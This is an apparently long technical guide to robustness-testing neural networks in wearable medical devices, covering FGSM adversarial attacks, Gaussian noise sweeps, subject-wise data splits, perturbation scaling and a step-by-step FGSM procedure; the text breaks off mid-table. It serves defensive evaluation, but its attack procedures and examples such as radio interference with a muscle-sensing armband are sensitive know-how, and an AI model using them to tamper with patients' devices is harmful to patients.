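# Testing neural models in wearable medical devices with FGSM attacks and Gaussian noise sweeps

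## Wearable medical models and the two robustness tests

Wearable medical devices record signals from the body, such as movement, muscle activity, heart rhythm, brain waves or blood glucose, and many now use a neural network to interpret them. The network's output can alert a caregiver, change an insulin dose or drive a motor strapped to a leg, so engineers often use two tests to measure how easily small changes in the input cause errors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the network's gradients to calculate a harmful change to the input, while the Gaussian noise sweep adds random noise at increasing strength. Both tests take little computation and produce a curve that is easy to mistake for an assessment of the whole device.

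### One signal, from sensor to motor

A stroke often leaves one leg weak, so the foot drops and the ankle no longer pushes off properly. *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait* (Weigend, Choe and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for an ankle exoskeleton, a motorised brace that supplies some of the missing force. To set the amount of force, the controller needs the joint moment, the turning force at the ankle. A gait laboratory can calculate joint moments using motion-capture cameras and force plates in the floor. Wearable sensors do not capture enough data for that calculation, as Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*. A neural network therefore has to estimate the moment.

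Three small motion sensors on the foot, shank and thigh, and an angle sensor at the brace's joint, together provide 16 channels of data, sampled 100 times a second. The controller keeps the latest 57 samples from each channel, a little over half a second of walking. This window of 912 numbers is the network's only input at any one time. The software first standardises each channel by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation there. A value of 2 therefore means two standard deviations above the mean, whether the channel measured degrees or degrees per second. The network then uses the window to estimate ankle torque per kilogram of body mass.

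Before the estimate reaches the motor, a low-pass filter removes most of what changes faster than about 7 times a second, which adds a delay of about 36 milliseconds, and the controller scales the result down to a fifth. Molinaro and colleagues processed the output of their hip-and-knee exoskeleton similarly. They raised the concern that a black-box network could produce a large wrong moment and the motor would act on it, but found that large errors were uncommon over roughly 10 million logged instants. Weigend and colleagues also used a ceiling-mounted harness when testing their prototype on a single stroke survivor.

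Many devices also filter the signal before it reaches the network. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) gives the usual steps in activity recognition as sensing, filtering, cutting the signal into windows, and classifying. FGSM normally alters the standardised window, after the filter has run, and some noise sweeps do the same. A filter that would have removed the disturbance therefore cannot affect the result. Smoothing after the network cannot affect it either, unless the tester measures the motor command as well as the estimate.

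The exoskeleton's network is a regressor, which means it outputs a quantity, as does a network that forecasts blood glucose. A classifier outputs a category, and the standard wearable example is seizure detection. *Artificial intelligence in wearable seizure detection devices* (Ho, Ostrem and Hillis, 2026) reviews 23 studies of such devices, most of them wristbands or ear-worn sensors. The wristbands measure movement, pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweating. In *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (2026), 37 patients wore such a sensor on the wrist or ankle. The software cut the recordings into 60-second windows, starting a new one every 30 seconds, and the network labelled each window as seizure or no seizure.

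The detector in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) reports a seizure only when at least 8 of 10 consecutive segments are positive, because stray positives are common and seizures usually last longer than one segment. An app then typically sends the detection to a cloud server and alerts a caregiver, according to *The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management*. The system can fail by missing a seizure or by raising a false alarm. Ho and colleagues list one wristband network that caught 93% of seizures in a study of 38 patients but raised 2.3 false alarms a day.

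### What the two tests measure

In an FGSM test, the tester picks a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single input value. The tester then computes the gradient of the loss, where the loss measures how wrong the output is. For each of the 912 values in the exoskeleton's window, the gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease would make the output worse. FGSM changes all the values at once, each by ε in the direction that makes the output worse, and the tester runs the network again.

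A Gaussian noise sweep doesn't require gradients. The tester adds an independent random draw from a normal distribution to every input value, records the model's performance, and repeats the test with stronger noise (larger σ). Some testers state the noise strength as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, where a lower figure means more noise.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the paper that introduced FGSM, offers an explanation for why the two tests give such different results. If a model only computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, and every weight has size m, then changing each input by ε in the harmful direction moves the sum by ε × m × n, because all the changes add up. If each input changes by ε in a random direction instead, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by only ε × m × √n. For a window of 912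 numbers, the harmful changes move the sum about 30 times as far as the random ones, though no single value has changed by more. Longer windows and extra channels widen the gap.

Real networks are nonlinear, so the slope that FGSM follows from the starting point can change before the step ends. The result is a near-worst direction, but not always the worst one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps within the same budget, recalculating the slope each time, and usually does more damage. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides good evidence that the linear explanation of FGSM is incomplete. It measured how often a network's behaviour bends along different directions and found more bending along the FGSM direction than along a random one, even though the attack works.

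The Gaussian noise sweep tests how a network responds to input changes in typical directions, while FGSM tests a change in a direction that random noise would almost never produce. A network can do well on one test and terribly on the other.

The tests also differ in what the tester must know about the model. FGSM is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, can still build a perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. The noise sweep requires no knowledge of the model.

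Both tests should produce a robustness curve, which plots performance against perturbation strength, because testing at a single strength can make a model look more or less robust than it is. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) presents a framework that runs both tests on seizure detectors for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity, and applies it to a large collection of hospital recordings. Its noise results show that the choice of performance measure matters. The detector caught 57% of seizures and raised 16.7 false alarms a day when noise was negligible, but caught 36% and raised 1.5 when noise was as powerful as the signal. Because heavy noise made the detector report fewer seizures of any kind, real or false, a plot of false alarms alone would show it improving as the recording got worse.

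### From images to body signals

The history of these tests starts with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it, and called the results adversarial examples. They also compared these with images altered by random noise. One small network that read handwritten digits got every image wrong after adversarial changes averaging 0.058, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, made the same network mislabel only 5% of images. Even when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the network still got about half of them right. The adversarial changes also fooled some networks with a different design or different training images, though often at much lower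 rates.

Finding those changes took a slow optimisation for each image. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, which made large-scale testing practical. They also ran a control experiment relevant to noise sweeps. An ordinary digit-reading network mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM images. Training a network on images with random changes of the same size only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training a somewhat larger network on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%.

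Researchers took several years to extend this to time series. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, ran FGSM on 85 public datasets and cut a strong classifier's accuracy by 43.2% on average. An iterated version cut it by 56.9%. Short recordings were harder to attack, which fits the addition argument, since they have fewer values to change. For one of those datasets, a two-lead electrocardiogram, Sarkar, Raj and Iyengar (2019), in *ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data*, list the classifier's baseline scores as 100% on clean signals and 5.3% after FGSM.

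In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) attacked time-series classifiers in white-box and black-box settings by first training a network to imitate the target. They found vulnerable models on all 42 datasets and specifically warned about health devices and wearables. Sah and Ghasemzadeh then tested whether a perturbation made for one person or one place on the body also worked on another in activity recognition from body-worn sensors. It mostly did when the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a particular one.

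By 2026, researchers were running such tests on seizure detectors and on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands. The underlying weakness remains, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows.

### Attackers, noisy sensors and new patients

It takes different evidence to establish whether a medical device is secure against an attacker, whether it tolerates sensor noise, and whether it will work on new patients. People who run these tests often hope to settle all three questions at once.

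Security depends on what an attacker can reach. An FGSM test assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and can adjust every number in the window exactly. That makes it a sensible benchmark for near-worst-case damage, and *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) uses FGSM and PGD for this purpose. The test does not show whether anyone could get such a perturbation into a device on a patient's arm. This is sometimes possible. In *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025), a radio signal sent from one metre away lowered the accuracy of a muscle-sensing armband from 97.8% to 58.3%. A good FGSM score does not make a device secure, since stronger attacks exist and an attacker may target the phone app or the cloud server instead. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes FGSM as the most widely used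 adversarial evaluation in the literature, but counts it as only one part of a model's security.

Sensor noise isn't designed to cause errors, so a random test suits it better than FGSM does. But Gaussian noise is probably not the disturbance that affects wearables most. Ho and colleagues point to movement artefacts and to data lost when a patient removes or adjusts the device. *Design and Evaluation of a Compact CNN for EMG-Based Wearable Systems* adds electrode placement and electromagnetic interference, and lists unauthorised modification as a separate kind of risk. In *When Certificates Fail* (2026), strong Gaussian noise and missing channels hurt models that read brain signals about as badly as the PGD attack did. That study added its disturbances after standardisation, so it presents them as tests of the model's input rather than simulations of the device.

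New patients raise the problem of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A stroke survivor's stride differs from a healthy one by more than a small ε added to each sample. *Two-Stage Personalized Gait Phase Estimation in Stroke Survivors During Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (Ryu and Hur, 2026) started with three networks trained on healthy walkers to estimate how far through a step the wearer is. Adapting the networks to each stroke survivor cut the error by between 61% and 84%. Most of the original error therefore came from the change in walkers, without any attack or added noise.

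Besides noise and attacks, Mohammadi and Zarei's framework simulates lost electrodes, different filters and other mismatches between hospitals. They argue that this makes a separate test on another hospital's recordings unnecessary. That is a reasonable assumption for differences in equipment, but much harder to accept for differences between people, because simulating electrode problems does not reproduce how seizures vary from person to person. They do at least test their detector on people absent from its training data.

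The direct way to test a wearable model is to freeze the algorithm and try it on new people. *An ESP32-S3 Multimodal Wearable Sensor Platform with Embedded XGBoost* describes a trial by Onorati and colleagues, who froze a wristband seizure detector and then followed 152 new patients over 429 days of monitoring. The patients had 66 convulsive seizures, which experts labelled from video and EEG. The detector caught 92% of those in children and 94% of those in adults, with 1.26 false alarms a day for children and 0.57 for adults.

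## Designing the test: people, signal units and perturbation size

Before running an FGSM test or a noise sweep, the tester has to decide which people the result should apply to, where in the signal path to add the perturbation and how large to make it in physical units. These are the most important choices in the test. It also helps to decide in advance what would count as a bad result.

### The claim and the harm

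"The model is robust" is too vague to test. A claim that a test could disprove specifies the people, the disturbance, the output and the limit on how much that output may change. For the ankle exoskeleton, the claim might be that when a stroke survivor who contributed no training data wears the brace, sensor errors within the manufacturer's specification change the motor command by less than a stated amount at every point of the stride.

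The tester should measure the output through which the device can hurt someone. An exoskeleton can do harm by pushing at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and an average error over a ten-minute walk can hide a bad push that lasts a fifth of a second. For a seizure detector, the worst failure is usually a missed seizure. A detector that needs 8 positive segments out of 10 can miss two and still raise the alarm, so the tester should count missed seizures as well as missed segments.

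*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) distinguishes between a model's performance on the recordings already in hand, on new recordings from the same people, and on new people. It recommends making new people the main analysis whenever the device will be used by new people, as most medical wearables are. If the owner calibrates the device at home, the tester can instead train on a person's earlier sessions and test on later ones.

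### Splitting by person

Testing whether a model works on new people requires a subject-wise split, in which no person appears in both the training and the test set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain why with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that diagnoses from walking speed alone will do no better than a coin toss on someone new, because the slow healthy person resembles a patient and the fast patient resembles a healthy person. If the tester takes ten recordings of each person and divides the recordings at random, the training set will contain recordings at exactly 0.4 metres per second labelled "healthy". The model will then score 100% because it has learned to identify the four people, which is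 much easier than diagnosing Parkinson's disease.

The same thing happens with real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a classifier on phone recordings of 30 people doing six everyday activities. It misclassified about 2% of windows under a random split and 7% to 9% under a subject-wise split. Almost half of the wearable and smartphone studies in their literature review used random splits. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, a large study with negative results, also found that random splits inflated performance, particularly when some people contributed many recordings.

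Overlapping windows make the leak worse. If each window has L samples and the next one starts s samples later, the two share (L − s)/L of their data. For the exoskeleton's 57-sample window, moving forward one sample at a time gives an overlap of 98%. A random split will then put a near-copy of almost every test window into the training set. Dehghani, Sarbishei and colleagues measured the effect on two exercise datasets, with 17 and 94 people, in *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows* (2019). For the two types of classifier most affected, moving from a random to a subject-wise split cut the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, by 10% to 11% without overlap and by 16% to 21% with it. Overlap had seemed to improve these classifiers by around 10%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when they were tested on new people.

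A robustness curve from a random split therefore starts too high, and the split can also lead the tester to choose the wrong model. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained 112 versions of a network that locates people in a mine from a phone's magnetic sensor. Median precision was 0.99 on a random split, 0.80 on new phones and 0.53 on new people. When 16 versions that failed everywhere are excluded, a version's rank on the random split had essentially no relation to its rank on new people. This was not a medical task and the size of the drop may not carry over, but wearables commonly use similar sensors and overlapping windows.

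A subject-wise split stops the leak, but the test windows are still not independent of each other. Shi and colleagues found that a 75% overlap gave almost four times as many test windows on two activity datasets, but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information about which of two classifiers was better. They also simulated pairs of classifiers with no real difference between them, where a standard significance test should wrongly find a difference about 5% of the time. Treating overlapping windows as independent raised this rate to 16.9%, or to 72.4% when the test was used to draw conclusions about new people. Comparing one average per person lowered it to 5.5%.

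A robustness test compares the same model's performance on clean and perturbed windows. The tester should calculate the change for each person, average over people, and base the uncertainty on the number of people. In one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues used, nearly 42,000 windows came from only 22 people. The two classifiers differed in accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a margin of about 0.4 points for those recordings and 4.6 points for new people. A team with 22 volunteers cannot justifiably report that a perturbation lowers accuracy for new users by one point.

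The split has to cover preprocessing as well. In *Real-Time Musculoskeletal Surrogates for Pediatric Cerebral Palsy*, Alam (2026) trained a network to estimate muscle forces in nine children. For each of six children, he trained on the other five and used only their data to calculate the means and standard deviations for standardisation. He tested the finished model once on the remaining three children. The standard deviations also determine how large a given FGSM ε is in physical units.

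### Where the perturbation enters

A tester can add a perturbation to the raw signal, the filtered signal or the standardised window, and a perturbation of the same numerical size can give very different results at each stage.

Adding Gaussian noise to the raw signal is the natural choice for simulating sensor noise, because the device's own filter can then remove some of it. White Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies up to half the sampling rate. At 100 samples a second that means 0 to 50 Hz, so a sharp filter that passes only frequencies below 10 Hz lets through a fifth of the noise power. Noise with σ = 0.1 before this filter has a σ of about 0.045 after it. A tester who adds noise with σ = 0.1 after the filter therefore exposes the model to noise more than twice as large, and may fail a device that would have passed with the noise added to the raw signal.

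FGSM perturbations often lose strength in a filter as well, since the sign of the change can flip from one sample to the next. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, tested this on spoken commands. They set FGSM to change 40% of a classifier's correct answers, then put a low-pass filter in front of a classifier trained on filtered speech. With the filter's cutoff at 500 Hz or below, FGSM changed fewer than 20%. The filter isn't a reliable defence, though, because they had calculated the FGSM perturbation for a model without it, and a different attack that used only frequencies already present in speech still changed at least 32% at every cutoff.

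Heart monitors raise the same issue. According to *ECGadv* (2019), electrocardiogram (ECG) devices normally filter out slow drift below 0.05 Hz and mains interference at 50 or 60 Hz. Its attack limits the perturbation's power in those bands so that the filter removes little of it. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) likewise keeps its perturbations within the frequencies that the filter passes. If the software can differentiate the filter, a tester can get a similar result by computing the gradient through both the filter and the model.

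Adding the perturbation after the filter is simpler and sometimes realistic. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) added theirs between the preprocessing and the network. They pointed out that many brain-computer interfaces send the preprocessed signal to a phone, a computer or the cloud, where an attacker could intercept it. This placement suits claims about that attacker but probably not claims about electrodes or motion sensors, because the perturbation may contain frequencies that the filter would have removed.

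Standardisation can also create impossible inputs. The exoskeleton's software standardises every window with the same fixed values, so a tester can convert any change back into sensor units. Some systems instead standardise each window by its own mean and standard deviation, which gives every window a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An FGSM step usually changes the mean or standard deviation, creating a window that no signal could have produced. Standardising it again may remove the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which deals with particle-accelerator equipment, avoids this by perturbing the original signal and computing gradients through the standardisation.

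If the aim is to compare the two tests, both should perturb the signal at the same point in the pipeline. Mohammadi and Zarei's seizure-detector audit adds noise before preprocessing and the adversarial perturbation after it, so its two curves don't share a horizontal axis.

### From ε to physical units

The physical size of an ε in standardised units is ε times the channel's standard deviation in the training data. If an accelerometer channel has a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s², ε = 0.1 would allow a change of 0.25 m/s² in every sample, or about 0.025 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a gyroscope channel, which measures rotation, has a standard deviation of 1.2 rad/s, the same ε would allow a change of 0.12 rad/s, or about 7 degrees per second.

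Whether that is large depends on the sensor. Bosch Sensortec's *Product flyer BMI270*, which covers a motion sensor for wristbands, smart shoes and ankle bands, lists a noise density of 160 millionths of a g per √Hz for the accelerometer and 0.008 degrees per second per √Hz for the gyroscope. (The full datasheet gives a slightly lower gyroscope figure, under 0.007.) Multiplying by the square root of the bandwidth gives the typical size of the noise, which over 50 Hz is about 0.0011 g and 0.06 degrees per second. An ε of 0.1 is therefore more than 20 times the accelerometer's noise and about 120 times the gyroscope's.

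Besides noise, the flyer lists a typical offset (a constant error in the reading) of up to 0.02 g for the accelerometer and 0.5 degrees per second for the gyroscope. At ε = 0.1, the perturbation is slightly larger than this offset for the accelerometer but 14 times as large for the gyroscope. Using the same ε for both therefore tests the accelerometer with a plausible calibration error and the gyroscope with an error far outside its specification.

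It makes more sense to calculate ε for each channel from the physical error. Matching the listed offsets would give ε ≈ 0.08 for the accelerometer and ε ≈ 0.007 for the gyroscope. With FGSM, the tester only has to multiply the sign of each gradient by that channel's ε. Using the same ε for every channel in raw units doesn't solve the problem, because it affects channels with little variation most.

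The way the device sits on the body can justify a larger perturbation budget. A loose strap could easily tilt a horizontal accelerometer axis by 1.5 degrees, which adds about 0.025 g of gravity to its reading. But this error would be nearly constant over a half-second window, while an FGSM perturbation can change sign at every sample. An FGSM perturbation of the same size is therefore not necessarily physically realistic.

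Other ways of scaling need their own conversion. Zhang and Wu prepared three EEG datasets in three different ways. For one, they subtracted the mean and divided by 10, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to one unit of the recorded signal for every person. For another, they divided by the standard deviation, so the physical size of a given ε depends on how variable the recordings are. Some systems use min–max scaling, which maps a channel's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of the channel's range. One extreme artefact in the training data can widen that range and make every perturbation larger without the tester noticing.

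### One scale for both tests

FGSM moves every value up or down by exactly ε, so its perturbation has a root-mean-square size of ε. This holds unless a gradient is exactly zero, which leaves that value unchanged, or a later step clips the result to an allowed range. Gaussian noise of strength σ has a root-mean-square size of about σ, so a fair comparison sets σ equal to ε.

The two perturbations then have equal power, but their largest values still differ. About a third of the noise values exceed ε in magnitude, and the largest in a window of 912 values will typically be more than three times ε. To match both power and largest value, a tester can add a random-sign control, which moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability. Any extra damage from FGSM compared with this control must come from the direction of its changes.

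Coda and colleagues define SNR as 10 × log₁₀(P_signal / P_perturbation), where P is power, the mean of the squared values. A standardised signal has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its power is 1. The noise has a power of σ², so σ = 10^(−SNR/20). The table gives the result for the sensors in the example above.

| SNR | σ, or matching ε | Accelerometer | Gyroscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.01 | 0.025 m/s² | 0.7 °/s |
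| 30 dB | 0.032 | 0.08 m/s² | 2.2 °/s |
| 20 dB | 0.1 | 0.25 m/s² | 6.9 °/s |
| 10 dB | 0.316 | 0.79 m/s² | 22 °/s |
| 0 dB | 1 | 2.5 m/s² | 69 °/s |

The conversion only works for a signal with unit variance and no offset. Testers often forget to remove gravity, which makes a vertical accelerometer axis read about 9.8 m/s² at rest. If they calculate signal power from the raw values, most of it comes from gravity, and noise labelled "20 dB" has a σ of about 1 m/s², four times the 0.25 m/s² it would have with gravity removed.

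Signal strength also varies between people. Someone who moves gently might produce an accelerometer signal with half the training set's standard deviation. Noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.25 m/s² gives an SNR of 20 dB for the average training recording but only 14 dB for this person. Setting the SNR separately for each window scales the noise to the signal, so it adds almost no noise when the wearer sits still. Fixed noise models a sensor better, because the sensor's electronics are about as noisy at rest as in motion. Either method can be useful, but the report has to state which one the tester used.

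### Grid, seeds and pass mark

The grid of strengths should run from zero to a level where the model clearly fails, with nonzero values that increase by a roughly constant factor. For the example sensors, 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 would work for both ε and σ. The 0.005 point is close to the accelerometer's own noise. The tester can add points at any physical budgets named in the claim.

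An unevenly spaced noise sweep can miss the level at which a detector begins to fail. Mohammadi and Zarei list noise settings of 0, 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100 dB, which correspond to σ = 1, 0.79, 0.56, 0.1, 0.003 and 0.00001 relative to the signal. The last two add almost no noise, and there is no setting between 0.56 and 0.1, where failure might well begin.

Noise tests need several random seeds at each strength, because a single draw may happen to do little harm. For a given trained model, FGSM normally produces the same perturbation every time, so repeating it adds nothing. Training is also random, so both tests should cover several training runs of the same design. Platte and colleagues found one design that passed comfortably on average over repeated runs, although its worst 5% of runs did far worse than guessing. They base the decision to deploy on that worst 5% instead of the mean. That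 seems right for a medical device, since the manufacturer will normally ship a single trained model.

The metric has to reflect the errors that could cause harm, and testers should choose it before seeing the results. Shi and colleagues compared two activity classifiers with almost identical accuracy, but one scored 13 points higher on macro-F1, which gives every activity equal weight. Sitting made up 52% of the windows and climbing or descending stairs under 2%, so one classifier's much worse performance on stairs barely affected its accuracy. For a device meant to prevent falls, performance on stairs matters most. Seizures are also rare, so a detector can miss many of them and still have high accuracy.

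Averages over people can hide just as much. Alam's force estimates had a pooled R² of 0.61 on the three held-out children, where 1 means perfect estimates and 0 means the model does no better than always outputting the average. For the individual children, R² was 0.73, 0.24 and −1.05, so for one child the network did much worse than always outputting the average. The pooled R² was as high as 0.61 partly because the children differed in how much force they produced. A pass mark should therefore include a limit for the worst-affected person as well as one for the average.

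The limit has to come from clinicians and engineers who know what error a patient can tolerate. For the exoskeleton, it might be a maximum change in ankle torque at each phase of the stride. If the team sets the limit after seeing the curve, there will always be some perturbation strength at which the device passes.

Testing at a single perturbation size can establish little about robustness. In *Hybrid deep learning-enabled framework for enhancing security, data integrity, and operational performance*, Naik, Surendranath and colleagues (2025) combine three networks to detect abnormal or tampered readings from ECG, blood-oxygen and temperature sensors. They tested the system with FGSM at ε = 0.1 and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.05. The AUC, which is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen abnormal window a higher score than a normal one, was 0.91 under FGSM and 0.89 under noise.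 They concluded from these tests that the system was robust to real-world tampering.

This result is strange because the random noise was half the size of the FGSM perturbation and should have done much less damage, yet it gave the lower score. The FGSM attack may have been faulty, or the difference may be due to chance, since neither result has an error margin. The smoothing filter in the pipeline could also have weakened one perturbation more than the other. One point per test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The size of the drop in AUC is also unclear because Naik and colleagues give the clean AUC as 0.96 in the text and 0.93 in a table.

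The noise setting is also hard to interpret. Some of the training data contained noise with σ = 0.2, four times the σ = 0.05 used in the test, so the test may have been easier than it looks. Detection accuracy also reportedly fell by 5% to 7% when the SNR dropped below 15 dB. With the min–max scaling used in the study, σ = 0.05 corresponds to 15 dB only if the signal has a standard deviation of 0.28. An ECG probably varies less than that because it stays near its baseline between heartbeats, which would put the test below 15 dB, where the detector had already lost accuracy.

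The results are also weak evidence of how the model would perform on new patients. The data were 18,432 windows from 64 people, and the five-second windows from one of the sources overlapped by half. Naik and colleagues used stratified cross-validation, which keeps the proportion of abnormal windows equal in each part of the data, but do not mention keeping each patient's windows in the same part. Splitting by patient and running both perturbations at 0.05 and 0.1 would have required little extra computation. Using the same strengths for both would have shown whether random noise really did more damage than FGSM. If it did, that would be a strong sign that something was wrong with the attack.

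## Attacking a classifier with FGSM

FGSM computes the perturbed window as x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), where x is the original window, L is the model's loss on it and ∇ₓL is the gradient of that loss with respect to the window's values. The code takes about ten lines, but it's easy to make a small mistake and still get a plausible robustness curve.

### Why the attack uses the sign

Suppose the window has n values and the attacker adds a small change δᵢ to each one. If the changes are small enough, a straight-line approximation of the loss is accurate:

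L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for value i, which is how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker wants the largest sum while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each value has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε when it is negative. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|, so the loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

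FGSM ignores the size of the gradient because its limit applies to each sample separately. It changes a sample that the model barely uses by the same amount as the most important sample in the window, since doing so doesn't restrict changes to the others. If the limit were on the sum of the squared changes, changing unimportant samples would leave less room to change important ones, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

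The sign step is exactly optimal only for the straight-line approximation, which is why testers also run PGD.

### A worked example with 384 inputs

The activity-recognition networks that Sah and Ghasemzadeh attacked take a 2.56-second window of movement as input. At 50 samples a second from each of three accelerometer axes, that is 128 samples per axis, or 384 values in total. A much simpler model with the same input would be a logistic regression that detects walking. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get the logit, z. The probability of walking is then p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, with some of each, and one window of real walking has a logit of 2.0, so p = 0.88.

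For a walking window, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to value i is (p − 1)wᵢ, or −0.12wᵢ. FGSM therefore lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each of the 384 changes reduces the logit by 0.02ε, for a total of 7.68ε.

| ε | Fall in logit | New logit | Probability of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.768 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
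| 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

The decision flips at ε = 2.0/7.68, or about 0.26. On an accelerometer channel with a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s², this changes every sample by 0.65 m/s² (about 0.066 g), more than three times the typical offset that Bosch Sensortec lists for its motion sensor. A constant offset of that size would probably do much less harm because it would shift every sample in the same direction, so much of its effect would cancel between the positive and negative weights, as it does with random noise.

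At ε = 0.1 the model still predicts "walking", so accuracy is unchanged even though the probability has dropped by 11 points. It is therefore worth recording the probability or the logit as well as the decision. A window with a clean logit of 4.0 would stay correctly classified until ε = 0.52. For a linear model, accuracy at each ε is the fraction of windows whose clean logit is large enough to keep the prediction correct under attack.

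The straight-line approximation gets the direction right here but underestimates the damage. At ε = 0.3 it predicts a rise in loss of 0.27, but the actual rise is 0.73 because −ln p curves upwards as p falls. The tester therefore has to rerun the model on the altered window instead of estimating the damage from the gradient.

### Running the attack on a multichannel window

For a window with C channels and T samples per channel, the procedure is:

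1. Freeze the trained model and put it in evaluation mode.
2. Run it on the clean window and save the prediction.
3. Convert each channel's physical limit into a budget ε_c in standardised units.
4. Calculate the loss and its gradient with respect to the window (not the weights). This gives C × T numbers.
5. Replace each number with +1, −1 or 0 according to its sign, multiply it by its channel's ε_c, and add the result to the window.
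6. Clip the altered values to the range the sensor can report.
7. Run the model on the altered window. Save the new prediction and probability, and the largest change in each channel as a check on the code.
8. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for every strength on the grid, scaling all the channel budgets together. The gradient comes from the clean window, so one calculation serves the whole grid.

Evaluation mode matters because, in training mode, dropout switches off random units and batch normalisation rescales each window using the other windows in the batch. An attack in training mode therefore follows the gradient of a network that differs slightly from the one in the device. Scripts that run a finished model often also turn off gradient calculation, which the tester has to turn back on.

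If each channel c has its own budget ε_c, the derivation applies to each channel separately, and each one adds about ε_c times the sum of its |g| values to the loss. Setting a channel's budget to zero leaves that channel unchanged, so the same code can attack through one sensor.

The effect of clipping depends on how the data are scaled. An accelerometer that reads up to ±4 g, with a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s², reaches its limits about 16 standard deviations from zero, far beyond the readings from ordinary walking. With min–max scaling, however, the lowest and highest training values sit exactly at the ends of the range. Sah and Ghasemzadeh scaled their data to run from −1 to 1 and clipped the altered features to the same range. A value already at 1 can't go any higher, so if many values lie near the ends, the average change is smaller than ε. Many gradients of exactly zero also reduce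 the average change, and they can be a symptom of gradient masking.

A tester can also calculate the gradient through more complicated processing than a filter. Zhang and Wu did this for a network that classifies imagined movements from spectrograms, which are images of how a signal's frequencies change over time. They reduced 22 EEG channels to 8, then converted these to spectrograms. Both steps are differentiable, so Zhang and Wu could perturb the original EEG. At ε = 0.05, average accuracy for nine people fell from 74.2% to 20.4%, while random changes of ±0.05 reduced it only to 72.2%.

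### True label or predicted label

The loss depends on a label, and there are two sensible choices. A tester normally has the true label, but someone who intercepts a patient's signal does not. Zhang and Wu therefore proposed unsupervised FGSM, which runs the model first and uses its own prediction, y′, as the label:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y′))

When the model classifies a window correctly, unsupervised FGSM is the same as ordinary FGSM. When the model is wrong, FGSM with the true label pushes the window further from the right answer, so the error normally stays. Unsupervised FGSM instead pushes the window away from the model's wrong answer, which can accidentally correct the error.

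Zhang and Wu's results show how much difference this makes. They trained three network designs on EEG from all but one person, tested each network on the person left out, and repeated this for each person. Two of their tasks had two classes. One was to detect the P300, a brain response to an image the person is looking for, in eight people, and the other was to detect the response to feedback about an error, in 16 people. They also ran the random-sign control. The last column of the table is the accuracy each network would have if all its answers were reversed.

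| Task and network | Clean | Random ±0.1 | Unsupervised FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Every answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, EEGNet | 69.85% | 69.78% | 30.85% | 30.15% |
| P300, DeepCNN | 69.92% | 69.82% | 30.95% | 30.08% |
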